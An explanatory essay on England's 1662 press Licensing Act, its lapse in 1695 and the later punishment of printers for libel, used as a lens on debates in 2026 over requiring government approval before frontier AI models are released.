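# From press licensing to punishment after publication: England after 1695 as a model for regulating AI

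## What is the difference between licensing a publication and punishing it afterwards?

Between 1662 and 1695, except for one gap of six years, an English printer needed an official's permission to print almost any book. The statute that required this expired in May 1695, and Parliament did not replace it. Printers could then publish without asking, and a government that objected to a book had to prosecute the author, printer or seller after it came out. The old system was licensing, which makes it unlawful to publish or release something without official permission. Licensing is the best-known form of prior restraint, the legal term for any government rule or order that stops a publication in advance, either outright or until someone gives permission. After 1695, the government still had after-the-fact liability, which is punishment or an order to pay damages that comes only once something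 is out or has done harm.

The English jurist William Blackstone later defined the liberty of the press as freedom from prior restraint, and American lawyers inherited the idea. It has recently entered the debate over AI. In May 2026 reporters learned that the White House was considering an order requiring companies to get government testing and approval before releasing frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Castro (2026) objected in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that a model is an information product, closer to publishing than to a drug, and that American law deals with defamation, fraud and incitement by imposing liability after publication. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, raised a similar concern in a news analysis carried the same month by Encode, an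 AI advocacy group. He worried that officials who check whether a model is "safe" may at some point end up checking speech.

The argument works only if AI models count as speech or something close to it. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, defends that premise under the First Amendment, which protects speech and the press in the US. Barthold argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and that an AI company makes editorial choices when it selects training data and sets guardrails. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether the files that make up a model are speech, but would still build free-speech protections into any licensing scheme. People who favour prior approval argue that if the newest models are as powerful as their makers claim, the first serious harm could be a catastrophe that is hard to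 repair.

### One book under the Act of 1662

Under the *Licensing of the Press Act 1662*, a book's subject determined who had to approve it. If a London bookseller wanted to publish a history of the recent civil wars in 1670, one of the Secretaries of State, the king's senior ministers, had to approve it because it touched on affairs of state. Law books went to the Lord Chancellor or the chief judges, and books on heraldry to the Earl Marshal. Other books, including those on divinity, medicine and philosophy, went to the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London, though the heads of the two universities could license books for printing there. All the main licensers could appoint deputies. The list still left gaps, as Deazley (2008) explains in *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662*, and in August 1663 the Crown gave the remaining categories to Roger L'Estrange, who was Surveyor of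 the Press until 1688.

The licenser received the whole manuscript, including the preface, dedication and tables. For a book in English he could demand two copies and keep one, so that nobody could alter the text after he had approved it. He then certified in writing that it contained nothing contrary to the Christian faith, the Church of England, the government or "good life or good manners", and the printer had to print that certificate, with the licenser's name, at the front of the book. The Act set no deadline for the reading, did not require the licenser to give reasons for a refusal and provided no appeal.

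The bookseller also had to enter the title in the register of the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers. Entry gave the owner the sole right to print the book, so the guild that helped police the press profited from the rules. The printer had to put his own name on the work and, if the licenser asked, the author's.

Much of the Act dealt with the trade and its equipment. Parliament wanted the number of master printers to fall to twenty for the whole country as existing ones died, not counting the king's printers and those of the universities. The archbishop and the bishop would fill any vacancy. Each master could keep two presses, or three if he had been a head of the Company, so twenty masters would have had little more than forty presses. Each master gave a bond of £300, with sureties, not to print anything unlicensed. A carpenter who built a press, or a smith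 who forged its ironwork, had to tell the Company first or forfeit £5. Masters also had to take on unemployed journeymen, because Parliament blamed idle workmen for much of the "secret Printing in corners".

Books from abroad could have undermined these controls, so the Act banned the import of most English-language books printed overseas. It sent other foreign books through the port of London, where a scholar chosen by the bishops and a member of the Company watched the bales being opened. Castro sees the same weakness in any American approval scheme for AI, since foreign developers will go on putting models online. Americans can download these models without their passing through a port where they could be inspected.

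Enforcement began with a search. Royal messengers carrying a warrant, or the heads of the Company with a constable, could enter any house or shop in the trade where they had reason to suspect printing, at any time they thought fit. Searchers needed a special warrant to enter the houses of peers and of people outside the book trade. They asked to see the licence. If there was none, they seized the sheets and took the offenders to a magistrate, who had to hold them in prison until trial. A first conviction barred a printer from the trade for three years, and a second barred him for life. The court could also impose a fine, prison or corporal punishment short of "Life or Limb".

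The searchers had to show only that a book had no licence, not that it was false, dangerous or insulting to the king. A harmless almanac printed without permission exposed its printer to the same penalties as a call to rebellion. Ordinary criminal law works differently, and this difference matters more than the severity of the punishments, which could be harsh under either system.

The Act was always temporary. Parliament passed it for two years from 10 June 1662, renewed it in 1664 and 1665, and let it lapse in 1679. A new Parliament under James II revived it from 24 June 1685 for seven years and then until the end of the next session. The revival is the last item in the *Administration of Intestates' Estate Act 1685*, which also renewed rules on selling cattle at Smithfield and planting tobacco. Parliament renewed the licensing Act once more in 1693. It expired in 1695 after the House of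 Commons refused to renew it again, largely for commercial reasons that the philosopher John Locke had helped to supply.

### The two methods on five points

| | Licensing | Punishment afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An official or a deputy | A court, once a prosecutor or an injured person brings a case |
| When | Before the public sees the work | After publication, sometimes long after |
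| On what evidence | The manuscript, and a guess at its effects | The published work, and whatever harm followed |
| Who bears the cost of delay | The author, the printer and the readers who wait | The injured person who waits for a judgment |
| What happens after a mistake | A good book stays unread, or a bad one circulates with official approval | A lawful publisher suffers punishment, or a harmful book has already reached its readers |

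Those entries describe books. Some of them carry over to AI models easily and others do not.

Castro argues that once a company needs permission, technical decisions inevitably become political, which is an objection to any kind of approval. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, objects more narrowly that the informal American reviews of that year gave companies no public standard for what made a model safe and no settled way to contest a decision. Londoño dislikes the idea of an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, but concedes that it would at least have to give technical reasons tied to specific risks. The 1662 Act fails on both Castro's and Londoño's grounds. A licensing law with published criteria, a deadline and an appeal would meet Londoño's objection but not Castro's. Punishment through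 the courts could also be political, since ministers could choose whom to prosecute for seditious libel, the English crime of publishing matter that brought the government, its officers or its laws into disrepute.

A seventeenth-century licenser had better evidence than anyone who tests an AI model. The licenser could read the whole text that was to be printed, and a second copy guarded against later changes. A model produces new output for each user, so a tester sees only a sample. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted in the Encode analysis, doubts that laboratory tests can reveal much about a general-purpose technology that people will use in countless settings, and fears that official approval would create a false sense of security. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* also rejects the comparison with drug approval, arguing that models are not drugs. The limits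 of testing are a fair argument against approval, but they also cause a problem for liability. If testing cannot reveal a danger in advance, a developer will find it hard to know what it may later have to answer for.

How much that matters depends on what a court asks after the harm. Under negligence, a developer is liable if it caused harm by failing to take reasonable care, so the evidence concerns what the company knew, what it tested and what a careful company would have done. Under strict liability, the developer is liable even if it took reasonable care, so the dispute is over whether its product caused the harm. Minnesota has a strict-liability law on "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude images of real people, which a federal appeals court is now reviewing. In *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, Kosseff (2026) expects that the case may settle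 what state of mind an AI company must have before a court can hold it liable.

The most practical argument against requiring approval is delay. AI companies often work in cycles of months, whereas, by Castro's figures, safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. A July 2026 article in Lawfare, an online legal journal, acknowledged that even a 90-day review before release puts participating companies at a disadvantage, because they ship later than those that stay out. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology notes that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally, and that delaying release extends the period in which outside experts cannot examine those models.

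Delaying a release can also be useful, though. Anthropic's Mythos model is very good at finding flaws in software, and Toner thinks the federal cybersecurity agency should have had early access so it could help operators of critical infrastructure prepare. Readers got no comparable benefit from waiting while a bishop reviewed a book.

The last row of the table, on mistakes, depends heavily on how a company releases its model. Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that make up an AI model, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Vagle explains that American frontier companies have traditionally kept their weights private, run the models on their own servers and sold access through an application programming interface, which lets customers' software send requests and receive answers. Other developers publish the weights, so users can run the models on their own machines.

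A company that keeps a model's weights private can switch the model off. Anthropic did so in June 2026, when it disabled two models for all its customers after a government order barred foreign nationals from using them, as described in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Once weights are public, no one can reliably collect the copies. A printed book fell between these cases, because messengers could seize the unsold stock but were unlikely to find every copy already in private hands. Switching a model off prevents further use but does not undo harm already done.

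### Why governments use both

Few governments have relied on one method alone. Deazley shows that before the 1662 Act, Charles II's ministers were already issuing warrants for the arrest of people who produced seditious libels, and that a 1661 statute punished treasonable words in speech or print. The ministers wanted licensing as well. The Act opened with an outright ban on heretical, seditious and offensive books, separate from its licensing rule. The printer's £300 bond also combined the two methods, because he pledged the money in advance against an offence he might commit later.

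The government also used both methods during the gap in licensing between 1679 and 1685. It turned to prosecutions for libel, according to WordDisk's online encyclopedia entry *Licensing of the Press Act 1662*, but in May 1680 the king also issued a proclamation to suppress all newsbooks that lacked official authority. In 1695, one of the reasons the Commons gave the House of Lords for letting the Act go was that the common law, built up through judges' decisions, could already punish the writers of treasonable and seditious books. Parliament removed the licence and left in place the punishments that had operated alongside it all along, so it is a little misleading to describe the change as a swap of one system for another.

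The proposals for AI are mixed in the same way. Castro opposes approval but accepts that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests models, should examine advanced systems for national security risks, and wants Congress to give it more money. Toner prefers to let regulators see a model early and advise on it, without the power to veto it. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, stresses that developers must keep monitoring and modifying a model after release, which would be true with or without an approval scheme.

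An official's power to refuse release is therefore a better test of licensing than whether the official examines the model beforehand. But it can be unclear whether an official has that power. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration then gave what the press called a green light for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress treats this as government approval in practice, although the executive order behind the reviews described them as voluntary.

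## Why did England stop licensing the press in 1695?

Parliament nearly ended licensing in 1693, two years before it did. The 1662 Act was about to expire, and the House of Commons put its renewal in a bill with other expiring laws, which made it awkward to oppose. The vote to renew it was still only 99 to 80, according to *Liberating the Press*, a University of Chicago master's thesis (Kazan, 2023). Edward Clarke, an MP and friend of John Locke, was the teller who counted the minority's votes. Clarke and Locke were Whigs, the party more suspicious of royal power than the rival Tories, who stood closer to the Crown and the established Church.

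In the House of Lords, some peers wanted to let any book be published without a licence if it named its author and printer. The House refused, and these peers entered a protest that the Act left learning at the mercy of a "mercenary, and perhaps ignorant, Licenser". They also complained that searchers could enter a peer's house without anyone first swearing an oath, which Kazan suspects was their real grievance.

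James Fraser, a Whig, had lost his post as licenser after passing a book that offended the Tories. His Tory successor, Edmund Bohun, lasted under five months. In January 1693 both Houses of Parliament asked the king to remove Bohun because he had licensed a pamphlet claiming that William and Mary ruled by right of conquest. Each party had now seen a licenser from the other party decide what it could read. In December 1694 Parliament passed the Triennial Act, which required a general election at least every three years, so neither party could count on choosing the next licenser.

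Bohun had written one of the clearest defences of licensing. When opponents said that the common law could punish a seditious paper after publication, he replied that by then it would "have done a great part of the Mischief intended". A pamphleteer quoted in *Habermas and the English Public Sphere Reconsidered* (Robertson, 2020) wrote in 1699 that a licence "stops the Contagion in the very Spring", whereas penal laws may take effect only after the infection has spread. People who want AI models approved before release make much the same argument.

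Opponents of licensing rarely answered this point directly. They tended to say that licensing had never stopped such books, and they seem to have been largely right. The bibliographer D. F. McKenzie examined 458 items printed in 1668 and found a licence of any kind on only 52. Kazan argues that officials never expected to license everything, and that a missing licence gave them an easy charge against a book they disliked for other reasons.

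### Locke's memorandum

In December 1694, or possibly January 1695, Locke wrote a critique of the Act for his friends in Parliament. He had spent 1683 to 1688 in exile in Holland, where the book trade was much freer. He, Clarke and the lawyer John Freke belonged to a small group called the College, which pressed political causes in the Commons.

Locke first objected to the ban on heretical, seditious, schismatical or offensive books. He wrote that these words were broad enough to mean whatever the governors of Church or State wanted at the time, and that no book could pass unless it suited their mood. He added that they might find the motion of the Earth heretical, as their predecessors had condemned the belief that people lived on the far side of the globe.

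In the passage that later readers remember, Locke wrote that he could see no reason why a man should not have "liberty to print whatever he would speak", and be "answerable for the one, just as he is for the other", if he broke the law in either. He argued that gagging a man in case he talked sedition made no more sense than chaining him in case he turned violent, and that a government that reasoned this way would end by locking up everyone it suspected might commit a crime. Locke took it for granted that some speech would remain criminal, but he objected to treating print differently from speech.

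A 1693 petition to Parliament had already pointed out that men could speak, preach and write "at their Peril" and asked why they should not print on the same terms. Charles Blount, a freethinking pamphleteer, had made the same argument in 1679.

Print is harder to punish than speech because a printer can leave his name off the page, whereas a speaker is usually there to be arrested. To address this, Locke proposed forbidding the sale of any book that lacked the name of its printer or bookseller, whatever it contained. That person would answer for anything unlawful in the book as if he had written it, unless he could produce whoever had given him the text. Locke did not require the author's name, so an author could stay anonymous as long as somebody in the trade was willing to accept the risk. In *Areopagitica*, his 1644 attack on licensing, John Milton had also been satisfied with registering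 at least the printer. Blount and the pamphleteer Edmund Hickeringill wanted the author named as well, as did the peers who lost the vote in 1693.

Kazan reckons that more than half of Locke's manuscript deals with the cost of books. The Stationers' Company held patents on many classical authors, and Locke thought it absurd that anyone should own the rights to works by writers who had died long before printing existed. The Company also kept out better foreign editions. Dutch booksellers sold more cheaply because their trade was "free & unrestrained", while English scholars paid to support what he called "a lazy ignorant Company of Stationers". He also accused the Church of wanting protection from any "bold enquirer". He noted that even the eager royalists who passed the Act in 1662 had thought it such an invasion of the subject's trade, liberty and property that they limited it to two years.

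Free Speech History's *1695*, a short online account, concludes that Locke was fighting high prices and intrusive searches, not arguing for a free press. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Locke's passage on speech and print, which the same account quotes. Robertson adds that price was itself a question of press freedom because, for scholars, a book they cannot afford might as well be banned.

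### Spring 1695

In November 1694 the Commons appointed a committee to review the laws about to expire. The committee recommended renewing the Licensing Act in January, but in February the House declined and told it to draft a new press bill instead, which Clarke introduced on 2 March. His bill did not require licensing, limit where printers could work, ban imports or set up a register of who owned which book. Freke and Clarke told Locke that the bill left "absolute Liberty for the printing every thing that is Lawful to Speak", which is close to Locke's own formula.

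Lord Somers, a leading Whig minister, at first urged them to proceed. He then changed sides, for reasons historians have not established, and guided the Lords towards renewing the old Act.

The Commons had left the Licensing Act out of a separate bill to continue several expiring laws, and the Lords put it back. The House of Lords Journal records that the Lords passed this bill with amendments on Monday 8 April and returned it to the Commons the same day. On 9 April, Freke and Clarke wrote to Locke that probably neither the old Act nor their own bill would pass that session.

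On 17 April Clarke reported eighteen reasons for rejecting the Lords' amendment, and the Commons adopted them. According to the House of Commons Journal, this came between a bill on corn exports and one concerning an attainder. Later that day members debated whether to expel a colleague for taking a bribe of two hundred guineas. According to History of Information's *The End of Pre-Publication Censorship Stimulates Newspapers and Other Publishing in England*, Clarke met representatives of the Lords the next day, and they agreed to leave the Licensing Act off the list of laws renewed by the continuation bill. The Act therefore expired when the session closed on 3 May, without anyone having to vote for a free press as such.

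### The eighteen reasons

About fourteen of the Commons' reasons concern money, trade or rules that could not work. The Stationers could enter other people's books in the register as their own. They charged "extravagant" prices for bad editions of the classics. The Commons also objected to the cap on printers and to the rule that made masters hire journeymen they did not need. The Act fixed no fee for licensing, so licensers could charge what they liked. According to the petition of 1693, licensing cost each bookseller or printer £20 to £40 a year.

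Delay was worst at the docks, where imported books had to wait for inspectors from the Company and the Church, who had no deadline. An importer could go bankrupt while his stock sat there, and wet books could rot. Customs officers risked their jobs if they opened a packet of books before the inspectors arrived, but they could not know that a packet held books until they opened it.

The other four reasons concern the power of officials over the subject:

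- The Act did not achieve its stated purpose, which was to prevent seditious books, and the common law could punish those without it.

- It banned "offensive" books without saying what was offensive. Had James II, a Catholic, kept his throne, books against Catholicism would have counted. (The Journal has a stray "not" in this sentence that reverses its meaning.)

- It let messengers search houses by day or night on suspicion.

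- It let judges impose any punishment they pleased short of death or mutilation.

Robertson traces several of the Commons' reasons to Locke, including the complaints about vague terms, searches of peers' houses and the price of the classics. But the Commons did not include Locke's sentence on speech and print. Their first reason, which appealed to the common law, came closest to it.

The practical and principled reasons for ending licensing overlapped. Roger L'Estrange, the longest-serving enforcer of the 1662 Act, had wanted few printers because he thought those short of honest work would print sedition to make a living. The cap on printers, the limits on imports and the Company's privileges were therefore part of the censorship. Members who attacked them as bad for trade were also attacking the government's means of controlling what people read.

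The Commons also had a tactical reason to talk about trade. They wrote their list to persuade the Lords, where the bishops sat, and the bishops were among the licensers. The list is therefore a poor guide to what members said to each other. In March 1695 Freke and Clarke noticed that supporters of the old Act were similarly careful, preferring to defend it as a protection for literary property because property was "a very popular word" and "Licenser is not".

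### The bills that failed

In May 1695, nobody could be sure that licensing had ended permanently. Kazan counts nine press bills between then and the Copyright Act of 1710. Only two reached a second reading, and one passed the Lords, but none passed the Commons.

Only one of the nine bills would have revived the 1662 Act, and it was still in committee when the session ended in 1696. The Commons had asked Clarke and Robert Harley on 26 November 1695 to bring in a milder bill. It would have let printers set up in York, Bristol and Norwich if they registered with the mayor or the bishop. Elsewhere they would have needed a special licence from the king or a bishop. Instead of getting a book licensed in advance, a printer could have handed each sheet to the licenser as he printed it. The Stationers objected because they wanted their influence back. The Church wanted more protection, and the Crown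 wanted to keep its power to grant patents.

In April 1697 the *Flying Post*, a newspaper, carried an advertisement suggesting that the government's new paper money was worth less than its face value. The Commons ordered the printer into custody and allowed the introduction of a bill to forbid publishing any news without a licence, but threw the bill out before its second reading. An eighteenth-century history of the Commons' proceedings explains that members saw the mischief a free press could do but "knew not where to fix the Power of Restraint", meaning that they could not agree on whom to trust with it.

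Another bill failed in 1699. William Cowper, an MP who was present, said members had thought it "contrary to the Liberty of a free people" to make any one person the judge of what was fit to publish. This is a much plainer statement of principle than anything in the 1695 list.

Later proposals were less restrictive. Thomas Tenison, the Archbishop of Canterbury, promoted several bills without licensing, which also failed. He complained in 1704 that he had lost "because they were bills of restraint". Lewis Maidwell, who wanted Parliament to fund an academy, suggested in 1700 that its head should record every title with the name of the printer or bookseller, but not read the text. Daniel Defoe proposed requiring names on books in 1704 and again in 1709. In 1711 William Mascall wanted printers to register titles and swear to the number of copies.

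A few people still wanted licensing, with its faults fixed. Around 1712 an anonymous lawyer proposed reviving the 1662 Act with more licensers, no fees and a limit on how long licensers could take to read a work. These changes would have met some of the Commons' complaints. Parliament instead passed the Stamp Act of 1712, which taxed newspapers and short pamphlets.

### Did press freedom come by accident?

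The Victorian historian Thomas Macaulay thought that the Commons "knew not what they were doing". He wrote that their objections were all matters of detail and that "not a word is said" about whether unlicensed printing was a blessing or a curse. Many historians have agreed with him. Alan Downie accepts his reading, and Jason Peacey, Robert Ingram and Alex Barber called the lapse an "accident" as recently as 2020.

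Robertson replies in the *Journal of Interdisciplinary History of Ideas* that Macaulay relied too heavily on one document. Locke's memorandum was circulating among MPs, and Blount had published an adaptation of *Areopagitica* in 1693. In January 1694 one MP told Bohun that "one side of our house is against any restraint of the press". Robertson also points out that Parliament later had repeated chances to reverse its supposed mistake and did not take them.

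He supports the case with counts from the English Short Title Catalogue, a database of early printed works:

| Year | Titles |
|---|---|
| 1670 | 1,434 |
| 1675 | 1,372 |
| 1686 | 1,389 |
| 1687 | 1,457 |
| 1691–94, yearly average | 1,749 |
| 1715 | 3,001 |
| 1718 | 2,112 |

The rise began while licensing was still in force, which Robertson puts down to the political and religious quarrels that followed the Revolution of 1688. The 1715 figure was the highest of its decade and came in the year of a rebellion, but output stayed well above its old level in the quieter decades that followed. The catalogue also understates the change, because it counts a newspaper as one title however many issues appear. In 1642, 64 periodicals produced 367 issues, whereas in 1710, 19 periodicals produced more than 2,300. Kazan reports that London had 50 printing presses in 1695 and 150 by 1705. A printer was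 at work in Bristol in the month the Act expired, and by the end of the year three new newspapers had joined the official *London Gazette*.

Robertson's longer comparison is weaker. He estimates that books per head in the British Isles rose from 4.3 in 1651–1700 to 6.9 in 1701–1750, but part of that rise comes from his assumption that the average print run grew from 500 copies to 600. At 500 for both periods, the later figure would be 5.7. In his totals, English titles grew by about 24%, while Scottish titles more than tripled and Irish titles rose fivefold, although the Act had governed only the English trade. He attributes some of that growth to the end of the Stationers' monopoly, which is plausible, but the effect is hard to separate from everything else that changed in half a century.

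These numbers are good evidence against historians who think the lapse changed little, but they cannot show whether anyone intended it, which was Macaulay's question.

Kazan doubts that arguments of principle explain the timing, because most of them had been available since Milton. By 1695, however, the economy had changed. Judges had upheld the king's power to grant trading monopolies in 1685 but ruled against it in 1689. Printers who had asked the king for a monopoly in 1663 were petitioning for free trade thirty years later. The government had also begun to borrow heavily from the public, and investors needed news. Locke put £500 into the new Bank of England, Freke £300 and Clarke £2,000.

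The part about monopolies fits the Commons' reasons well, but none of the eighteen reasons mentions public credit, so the part about investors does not fit. The 1697 bill is evidence against that part, since a threat to public credit led the Commons to consider licensing the news. Kazan's thesis suggests another reason, which may deserve more weight. In 1693 the Crown had convicted the printer William Anderton of treason for his pamphlets and executed him, so ministers knew they could punish printers severely without licensing.

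The end of compulsory licensing seems to have been deliberate, since Clarke's bill had already dropped it before the Lords tried to bring it back. But that bill would still have regulated the press, and its supporters did not set out to leave printing without its own statute. That happened because the two Houses could not agree in 1695 and every later bill failed.

Barber (2013), in *Why don't those lazy priests answer the book?*, argues that many contemporaries opposed the free press and lobbied enthusiastically for the prosecution of books and authors. Robertson thinks Barber understates the influence of Matthew Tindal, the best-known campaigner against licensing after 1695, but concedes that such campaigners were a minority and that most of the clergy wanted licensing back. The demand for prosecutions was compatible with Locke's scheme, which depended on holding someone responsible for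 a bad book, but Locke had not said who should bring the case. Barber finds that freethinkers and clergy argued over whether the government, the Church or the public should do it, and over how much publicity a trial needed to deter others.

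## How were printers and authors punished after 1695?

After 1695, the government usually brought the court cases against authors and printers. Robert Crosfeild, a pamphleteer who attacked corruption in office, went to prison in 1696 and, Robertson notes, returned several times. Ministers relied mainly on the law of seditious libel. According to Goff's *Early English Newspapers and the Law*, this law had widened during the late seventeenth century until it covered almost any written or printed criticism. A convicted publisher could face a heavy fine, indefinite imprisonment and an expensive bond for his future behaviour.

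Daniel Defoe was fined, pilloried and imprisoned for *The Shortest Way with the Dissenters*, which he published anonymously in December 1702. It parodied a High Church Tory calling for Dissenters, Protestants who worshipped outside the Church of England, to be banished and their preachers hanged. Some readers took it for a sincere proposal and were furious when they learned who had written it. The government offered a £50 reward for finding Defoe, and officers caught him in May 1703. He pleaded guilty in July, apparently hoping for mercy, so no jury considered the pamphlet. The court fined him 200 marks (about £133), sentenced him to stand in the pillory three times and required him to find people who would guarantee his good behaviour for seven years. He had to stay in prison until he met these terms.

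The crowd at the pillory is said to have thrown flowers instead of stones at Defoe. Prison hurt him more, because his brick and tile works failed while he was in Newgate. In November the minister Robert Harley arranged his release and soon had him writing for the government.

Guarantors stood to lose their money if the offender published another libel, so they had good reason to stop him. Punishment for one publication could therefore restrain the next, even though no official read it in advance. The House of Lords went further in 1710, when it convicted the clergyman Henry Sacheverell over two printed sermons that seemed to condemn the Revolution of 1688. Its judgment, in *Records of Judicial Cases (1691-1710)*, imposed a prior restraint as a sentence by barring him from preaching for three years. It also ordered the hangman to burn the sermons.

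### What the prosecutor had to prove

The prosecutor in a libel trial had to prove that the defendant had published the paper and that its words meant what the charge alleged. Writers often used irony or left names blank, so the prosecution explained each doubtful phrase in the charge with a gloss called an innuendo. When a radical publisher printed a fable about a tyrannical gamecock in 1793, for example, the prosecution alleged that the bird meant George III. The jury decided whether the gloss was right. The judges then decided, as a question of law, whether the paper was a libel, and they inferred criminal intent from its words, so a defendant who had clearly sold a paper with an obvious meaning had almost nothing left to argue before the jury.

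A bookseller could be convicted even if someone else in his shop made the sale. In 1770 the Crown prosecuted John Almon because his shop had sold a magazine reprinting an attack on the king by the anonymous writer Junius. Lord Mansfield, the Chief Justice, ruled that a sale in the shop was enough evidence against its owner unless he could rebut it, which came close to strict liability for anyone who kept a bookshop. The jury convicted Almon, and the court imposed a small fine and required bonds for his good behaviour for two years.

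Truth was no defence to a charge of criminal libel. In 1820 Sir Francis Burdett, a radical MP, stood trial for a letter condemning the killing of demonstrators by cavalry at Manchester the year before. He offered to prove that his account was accurate, but the judge refused to hear the evidence. According to *Records of Judicial Cases (1763-1820)*, the judge held that a libel depended on "the temper with which it is published". If truth mattered, he said, an honest man might be convicted for a mistake. He added that nobody should accuse another person of a crime in print, because the courts existed for that. His concern for the honest man is less persuasive because the existing rule did not protect such a man either. Burdett received three months in prison and a £2,000 fine. Parliament did not allow truth as a defence until 1843, and then only if the defendant also showed that publication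 was for the public benefit.

Chief Justice John Holt gave the best-known justification for punishing this crime in 1704. John Tutchin's newspaper, the *Observator*, had accused the government of putting corrupt men in charge of public business, and the Attorney General prosecuted him over six issues. Tutchin's lawyers argued that a paper was not a libel unless it attacked a particular person. Holt called this "a very strange doctrine". He told the jury that every government needed the people's good opinion, and that none could survive if people could spread a bad opinion of it without answering for it. He asked them whether Tutchin's words tended "to beget an ill opinion of the administration".

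Under that test, well-founded criticism was at least as dangerous as false criticism, because readers were more likely to believe it. The jury convicted Tutchin, but the court set the verdict aside over a mistake in the dates on the jury paperwork. The Crown did not try him again, so he was never sentenced, although his case provided the leading statement of the law.

### Did the judges enlarge the crime because licensing had gone?

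The legal historian Philip Hamburger argued in *The Development of the Law of Seditious Libel and the Control of the Press* (1985) that Holt and his colleagues had largely remade the offence. Seventeenth-century governments had controlled print mainly through licensing and had kept treason charges for the worst cases. The older law of libel, in Hamburger's account, dealt mostly with attacks on identifiable people and was poorly suited to controlling a commercial press. A year after licensing lapsed, Parliament made treason harder to prove by giving defendants a copy of the charge and the help of lawyers, and by tightening the rule that required two witnesses. The judges responded by extending libel to control the press as licensing had done. If Hamburger is right, the doctrine that Tutchin's lawyers put forward was the old law.

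Other scholars find more continuity. *The Crimes of Seditious Libel and Seditious Speech* traces the crime to Star Chamber, a royal court that used it against dissidents such as William Prynne and John Lilburne before being abolished in 1641. On this account, Holt adopted the court's precedents after 1688 and built a framework of special rules around them. Rushton's *The Rise and Fall of Seditious Words, 1650 to 1750* adds that ordinary local courts also punished words against the government throughout the seventeenth century. The magistrates in the northern records he studied applied the label "seditious" inconsistently, sometimes to private insults, so Holt had a body of practice to draw on but not much of a definition.

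The dispute is mostly about how much Holt added. It is much easier to show that the government relied on libel law when it lost licensing, because this happened twice. The Crown prosecuted the journalist Henry Care, among others, during the earlier gap in licensing, as Goff describes. Rushton also finds that prosecutions for seditious speech declined after 1700, except during panics over risings by the Jacobites, who wanted to restore the exiled Stuarts. He suggests the authorities may have become more concerned with print.

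Printers could also still be prosecuted for treason. An Act of 1707 made it treason to maintain in writing or print that the exiled James Stuart had a right to the throne. In 1719 John Matthews, a printer of about eighteen, produced a pamphlet called *Vox Populi, Vox Dei*, which turned the Whigs' own principles against them by arguing that James should be king because the people wanted him. Workers from his family's printing house gave evidence against him, a jury at the Old Bailey convicted him, and the government hanged him at Tyburn that November. He seems to have been the last printer executed in England for something he had printed. Ministers could still frighten the trade without a licensing law, but the 1707 Act applied to only a few subjects, and nearly everything else fell under seditious libel.

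### Punishment before a verdict

For most serious crimes, a grand jury of local men first heard the prosecutor's evidence and could throw out a weak charge. The Attorney General could avoid this step in a libel case by filing an information *ex officio*, a charge made on his own authority. The publisher then had to appear in court whenever the Crown called him, and often had to find sureties. The Attorney General did not have to bring the case to trial promptly, or at all. From 1808 a judge could order the arrest of someone charged this way and imprison him if he did not find bail.

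Lord Folkestone challenged the practice in 1811. Hansard's *HC Deb 28 March 1811 vol 19 cc548-612* records his motion for an account of every such charge for libel since 1801, with the dates of each publication and every later step. Those dates would have shown how long people had been waiting. The Victorian historian Thomas Erskine May later reported forty-two charges from 1808 to 1811, of which twenty-six reached trial. Defendants who were acquitted still bore their own legal costs. In 1795 a writer in a Norwich journal asked what hope an "acquitted felon" had after a long imprisonment had ruined his business.

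Searches also continued after the Act that had authorised them expired. The secretaries of state still issued warrants to find people who had written or printed libels. Some of these were general warrants, which named nobody and left the king's messengers to decide whom to arrest. On 23 April 1763, issue 45 of the *North Briton*, a paper run by the MP John Wilkes, attacked the king's speech praising the peace treaty that had ended the Seven Years' War. The secretary of state, Lord Halifax, issued a general warrant, and the messengers arrested forty-nine people, including Wilkes, whom they took to the Tower of London.

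Chief Justice Charles Pratt, later Lord Camden, freed Wilkes within a week because MPs had a privilege against arrest, which in his view covered libel. He did not free Wilkes because the warrant was general, and he rejected Wilkes's complaints that it cited no evidence and did not set out the offending words. Both Houses of Parliament then resolved that the privilege did not cover libel.

People who sued the messengers posed a more lasting challenge. A jury gave William Huckle, a journeyman printer, £300 for about six hours in custody, although the messenger holding him had given him beefsteak and beer. Wilkes won £1,000 from an under-secretary in 1763 and £4,000 from Halifax in 1769. By 1765 the judges of the King's Bench, the main criminal court, had unanimously condemned general warrants.

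John Entick's case, decided in 1765, is often cited for the same point, but *Entick v. Carrington* in Howell's State Trials explains that it mainly decided whether the government could seize an accused libeller's papers. According to the report on BAILII, a legal database, the warrant named Entick and listed the issues of the *Monitor* that he had helped to write. It ordered the messengers to bring him in with "his books and papers", without saying which. Camden held that the government could not seize such papers, since no statute or precedent allowed it, and Entick kept the £300 that a jury had awarded him.

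The government's lawyers had argued that such searches were necessary because it was better to prevent a libel than to punish it afterwards. Edmund Bohun had defended licensing the same way in the 1690s. Camden answered that if Parliament thought so, "they will revive the Licensing Act", and since it had not, he assumed it disagreed. Camden, the Chief Justice of the Common Pleas, was treating the lapse of licensing seventy years earlier as a decision that bound ministers, though some historians call it an accident. He also thought libel needed searches less than any other crime, because publishers committed it "in open daylight" and every copy was fresh evidence. That was true of publishers, but anonymous authors were much harder to find.

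Wilkes fled to France, and a jury still convicted him in his absence in 1764. When he came back in 1768, the court sentenced him to twenty-two months in prison and fines totalling £1,000 for publishing issue 45 and an obscene poem. By then he was a popular hero, and the voters of Middlesex had just elected him to Parliament.

### What were juries allowed to decide?

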